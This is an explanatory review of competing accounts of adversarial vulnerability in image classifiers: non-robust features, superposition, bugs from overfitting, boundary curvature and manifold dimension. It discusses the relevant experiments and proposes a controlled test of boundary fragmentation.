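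The best-known account of adversarial vulnerability is that models rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the class but are easy for an attacker to reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has lowered y·f(x) on every image as far as the perturbation budget allows. For example, a feature with an average of 0.3 is useful, but it is not robust if the attacker can lower the average by 0.5, to −0.2, because it then points to the wrong class on average.

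The fourth account involves superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so changing one feature also changes the network's reading of others. For 400 features in 100 dimensions, the typical cosine between two directions is at least 0.087. If all the overlaps were that size, an attacker could lower the reading of one feature by 1.7 by changing each of the other 399 by 0.05. With only 100 features, the directions could all be at right angles, which would eliminate this interference.

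Superposition can't be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. The two-pixel model A, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3, has no hidden layer in which features could interfere, but its boundary is only 0.4 from the image (1, 0.5). The superposition explanation is easiest to test in a small artificial network, where the experimenter chooses the features and can vary how many share a layer. In a network trained on photographs, nobody has a complete list of the features, so any measure of their overlap is indirect.

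The accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Boundary distance | Saliency | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Close to the margin divided by the size of the gradient | Each class's gradient map hardly changes during an attack | High if models learn similar weights |
| Tilted boundary | Short in directions where the data hardly vary; longer with good regularisation | Sensitive to patterns that rarely vary in real images | Low if each model tilts differently |
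| Non-robust features | Longer if the features are removed from the training data | Sensitive to faint patterns that help to classify new images | High between models trained on similar data |
| Superposition | Shorter as more features share a layer | Sensitive to features unrelated to the object | High only if the same features overlap in both models |

These accounts are compatible, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. A non-robust feature could work through a nearly linear response, and one network could have both a tilted boundary and overlapping features.

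### Training on adversarial images

Ilyas and colleagues tested the non-robust-feature account by changing the training data. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. A picture of a dog with an invisible perturbation might now be labelled "cat". They trained a network from scratch on these images and tested it on normal images with their correct labels.

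In one version of the experiment, the wrong label was always the next class in the list. A network that learned only what people can see would also put each normal test image in the next class, so its accuracy would be close to zero. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports that the original experiment reached 43.7% accuracy with perturbations of L2 length 0.5. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify normal images.

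In another version, the wrong labels were random. This version is weaker evidence because robust features can leak into the perturbations. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature's average agreement with the label starts at zero, and shifting it towards each label raises the agreement to 0.1, which a network could learn from. If every label is swapped instead, the agreement starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong answer. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-label version to robust features.

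Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, interprets the relabelling experiment differently, as a possible case of a new network learning from another network's mistakes. He trained a model on images that were all mislabelled but not perturbed, and it still learned to classify normal test images. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is compatible with their account. If a classifier labels a horse on a green background "frog", a new network can learn to associate green with frogs, which helps because many frogs appear on green backgrounds. The reply seems right, but it also means that useful information in a classifier's errors is not unique to adversarial examples.

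A second intervention removed non-robust features. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues altered a randomly chosen image until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically, then gave the altered image the training image's label. Features that the adversarially trained network ignored should then have had no relation to the labels. Ordinary training on these altered images produced a network with some robustness on the original test set. When an ordinary network guided the alterations instead, the resulting network had almost no robustness. This control shows that the procedure alone doesn't create robustness.

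The gain is small against larger perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 61.6% with adversarial training and 2.0% with ordinary training on the altered images. They conclude that these images still contain non-robust features. That is plausible, but ordinary training could also introduce weaknesses that adversarial training prevents. The experiment shows that the data affect vulnerability, but it does not show that they account for all of it.

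### Adversarial examples that teach nothing about the target class

Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network without containing useful features of the wrong class. He trained a ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different random starting points. The attack then minimised

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss, f is the attacked network, the fᵢ are the other ten, t is the wrong class and y is the true one. Each step pushed the attacked network towards the wrong class while keeping the others on the true class. He then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images. In the table, "next class" means the class after the true one, which is what the visible content of the training images would teach.

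| Perturbation | Success on attacked network | Transfer to a new network | Retrained network predicts true class | Retrained network predicts next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost as often as those from PGD, but they rarely fooled other networks, and the retrained networks learned what people can see in the images. An adversarial example therefore doesn't need to contain useful features of the wrong class. Nakkiran's examples may still contain features of the true class, because the second term in the loss rewards them. This could be one reason why the retrained networks predicted the next class so often.

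Nakkiran also built a dataset whose images contain no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from about −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier withstands L∞ perturbations of up to 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 had learned 10,000 training images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction for nearly every test image. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. Engstrom and colleagues add that standard networks do not become vulnerable on this dataset without label noise or overfitting.

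This is a convincing causal test because the vulnerability appears and disappears with the suspected cause. It shows that overfitting to wrong labels can cause adversarial examples, but not how often this happens with photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues make two fair points in their reply. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a model's bugs will not remove those examples. They also see Nakkiran's result as support for their explanation of transfer, since perturbations without useful features of the wrong class didn't transfer.

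"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is less convincing in its claim that networks trained on next-class labels learn the non-robust features more strongly than the visible ones. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD, this was true for L2 but not for L∞, where 23.7% of predictions followed the non-robust features and 40.4% followed the visible ones. The repeat also used an L2 budget five times as large as the original experiment, in which 43.7% of predictions followed the non-robust features, so the two aren't directly comparable.

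Both kinds of adversarial example exist, so Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each is. They trained four more networks identical to the attacked one except for their random starting points. For each successful attack, they measured how far the perturbation shifted the four networks' average probabilities, then divided that shift by the typical difference between normal images of the two classes. A result near 1 means the perturbation also changes the class the other networks predict, while a result near 0 suggests a bug peculiar to the attacked network.

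On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful small perturbations were bugs, while most larger ones changed features that the other networks also used. Against an adversarially trained network, the attack needed a perturbation budget of about 32/255 to change these shared features. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its parameters change slightly, protected mainly against the bugs.

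Some perturbations may count as bugs under this score only because they are small. Suppose a perturbation lowers the other networks' logit margin from 10 to 4. With two classes, the probability of the true class falls only from 99.995% to 98.2%, so the score stays low even though the perturbation has removed 60% of the margin. Measuring the change in logits as well would reveal this loss.

In a separate test that doesn't depend on the score, Crawford and colleagues applied the small rotations, crops and colour changes from training to adversarial images made at 16/255. Ordinary PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method kept theirs 3.9% of the time and returned to the true class 85.7% of the time. The two kinds of image therefore behave differently even on the network they were made to fool.

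### Directions that serve both classification and attack

Jetley and colleagues studied whether the directions an attacker exploits are the ones a network needs to classify images. For each class, they used DeepFool to find points on the boundary between that class and all the others. They averaged the boundary's curvature over these points and extracted the directions in which it curved most and least. Then they added each direction's pattern to ordinary images or subtracted it from them, and recorded the class scores.

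In one example, adding or subtracting a pattern of stray gashes changed a CIFAR-10 network's prediction from "bird" to "frog". Moving along the flattest direction for "automobile" left the prediction for a truck largely unchanged. The network also responded similarly to a given pattern from image to image, which explains why one perturbation can fool a network on many images.

Jetley and colleagues found that classification performance and vulnerability were closely linked within the spaces that these directions span. They conclude that a defence that suppresses the network's response to these directions will reduce accuracy unless it also makes deeper changes to the network or its training. This fits the non-robust-feature account better than the tilted-boundary one, in which the attacker exploits directions that contribute little to classification.

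However, a shared direction doesn't by itself make a model fragile. In every linear classifier with two classes, the direction that separates the classes is also the one an attacker exploits. Removing the direction (3, 4) from model A's inputs would make it immune to attack, but it would also give every image the same output. The robust linear classifier for Nakkiran's black and white images also uses one direction, but an attacker has to change every pixel value by more than 0.9 to exploit it. Vulnerability therefore also depends on the distance to the boundary along the shared directions. The experiments also used networks that were already trained, so they can't show why training produced these directions.

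### Controlled tests of data and training

Li and colleagues retrained networks while changing one suspected cause at a time. To test linearity as a cause, they trained networks on handwritten digits with different amounts of weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Weight decay clearly affected how confident the networks were in their predictions on adversarial images. But the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly, so the test did not show that smaller weights made the networks more robust.

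They also tested whether vulnerability depends on softmax probabilities adding up to one. Replacing softmax with a separate probability for each class lowered the network's confidence in its answers under attack. Accuracy was higher than with softmax under weak attacks but lower under strong ones. The training loss changed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint on the probabilities.

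Another experiment removed hard training images. Li and colleagues trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and identified the images that all ten consistently misclassified. A larger network trained without these images was more accurate under attack than one trained on the full set. As a control, they also trained a network after removing the same number of random images. The result supports the idea that hard images contribute to vulnerability, but not specifically their theory that a network creates fragile "bridges" to connect such images to the rest of their class. Some hard images may be mislabeled, as in Nakkiran's artificial dataset.

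Li and colleagues next varied the number of classes, from the digits 0 and 1 up to all ten. Robustness fell as classes were added, both when each new digit brought its own training images and when the total stayed at 10,000 images. The amount of training data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole trend. But the choice of digits could explain it, because 0 and 1 look very different, while later additions such as 8 and 9 resemble digits already in the set. Repeating the test with randomly chosen pairs and groups of digits would separate the effect of the number of classes from the effect of their similarity.

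Their last test concerned the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class. They trained ResNet-50 on three datasets, each with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so two images from the same class often differed more than two from different classes. The second used ordinary ImageNet classes. In the third, each class was random noise within its own brightness range. Robustness was lowest for the photo-editing styles and highest for the noise.

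These datasets differ in many other ways, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. The experiment also increased the overlap between the brightness bands in steps, and robustness fell as the overlap grew. This is better evidence because it varies the suspected factor within one kind of image. But more overlap also makes the classes harder to tell apart without an attack, so only the part of the fall in robustness that exceeds the loss of ordinary accuracy counts as evidence.

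All these tests used the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. Li and colleagues chose it because a strong attack might have reduced every network's accuracy so far that no differences remained. But under a weak attack, gradient masking can look like robustness. A strong attack with smaller perturbation budgets would have preserved the differences without this risk.

### Exponential misalignment

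Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are vulnerable because they confidently assign far too many images to each class. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for cats, for example, as the set of images that the network classifies as a cat with at least about 90% probability. If this set extends in nearly every direction, almost any image will be close to it.

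To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' main axes, the participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ².

The participation ratio measures how many dimensions the variance is spread across. Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, while variances of 100 and 1 give 1.02. The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of one class.

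Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 already trained networks and found that the more robust ones had lower ratios, down to about 250, and perceptual manifolds that were farther from random images. A simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid shows why this distance should grow as the dimension falls. But none of the networks had been trained to reduce this dimension, so the study finds a correlation in real networks and a causal link only in the simplified model.

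The sampling method could create much of the correlation. A tiny change to random noise is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, very close to the measured value. A robust network requires larger changes, which make its samples less like noise. The dimension may therefore be partly a consequence of vulnerability instead of its cause.

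Researchers could check the measurements by starting the sampling from photographs instead of noise. Salvatore and colleagues did this for distance and found a strong correlation with the distances obtained from noise, but the dimension measurement is more doubtful. If a fragile network's samples still resembled the photographs they started from, the ratio could be close to 10 instead of 3,060. Researchers could then test for causation by training otherwise identical networks with and without a penalty on the dimension, and measuring whether the penalty moves the boundary away from real images.

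### A test of boundary fragmentation

Zheng and colleagues used pictures of five published models to suggest that continuous boundaries make a model harder to attack. To test whether fragmented boundaries cause vulnerability, a researcher could train ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without a smoothness penalty. Both groups would use the same images, number of training steps and data augmentation. Training ten networks in each group, with random starting points matched between the groups, would show how much the results vary by chance.

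The choice of penalty is important. Penalising the size of the gradient would directly increase the boundary distance, whether or not fragmentation mattered. A better penalty would target bending:

‖z(x + v) − 2z(x) + z(x − v)‖²,

where z is the list of logits, x is a blend of training images and v is a step towards another image. This is zero for a linear function, however steep it is. The researcher should rescale the logits to a fixed size first, because a network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking them without moving its boundary.

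Two more groups of networks would strengthen the test. The first would be trained with a small reward for bending instead of the penalty, to see whether more fragmentation makes networks more vulnerable. The second would be trained with extra weight decay, adjusted until its accuracy on unaltered images matched that of the smoothed networks. If the second group became as robust as the smoothed networks, the change in fragmentation would not be needed to explain the improvement.

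The researcher would first calculate Somepalli and colleagues' fragmentation score over many planes, to confirm that the penalty had worked. The next step would be the checks for gradient masking, including an attack designed for the smoothed networks. Then come three comparisons on the same test images:

1. The boundary distance, taken as the smallest perturbation that several strong minimum-norm attacks find for each image.
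2. The query cost, shown as success curves for one score-based and one label-only attack, with failures included.
3. The transfer rate at several fixed budgets, using a separate set of surrogates that is the same for every group.

If fragmentation causes vulnerability, the smoothed networks should have decision boundaries farther from their inputs, take more queries to attack, and be harder to fool with adversarial examples made for other networks. The networks trained with a reward for bending should show the opposite.

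| Fragmentation | Boundary distance | Query cost | Transfer to the network | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Rises | Falls | Supports the hypothesis |
| Falls | No change | No change | No change | Refutes it for these networks |
| Falls | No change | Rises | No change | The search is harder, but errors are just as close |
| Falls | No change | No change | Falls | The nearby errors lie in different directions from the surrogates' |
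| No change | Rises | Rises | Falls | The penalty works in some other way |

The researcher should decide in advance how small a change to treat as no change. Suppose the median L2 distance averages 0.20 in the unpenalised group and varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. With ten networks per group, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of about 0.0045, so the experiment could reliably detect an increase of 0.02, or 10%. If fragmentation halved and the distance rose by less than 10%, fragmentation would be at most a minor cause of vulnerability in these networks.

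Even if the results supported fragmentation as the cause, curvature could also explain them, because a penalty on bending makes the boundary less curved and may change its thickness. The researcher could also reduce fragmentation by making the networks much wider, since Somepalli and colleagues found that very wide networks have few separate regions. If the wider networks were as unfragmented as the penalized ones but their boundaries were no farther from the images, curvature would explain the penalty's effect better than fragmentation.
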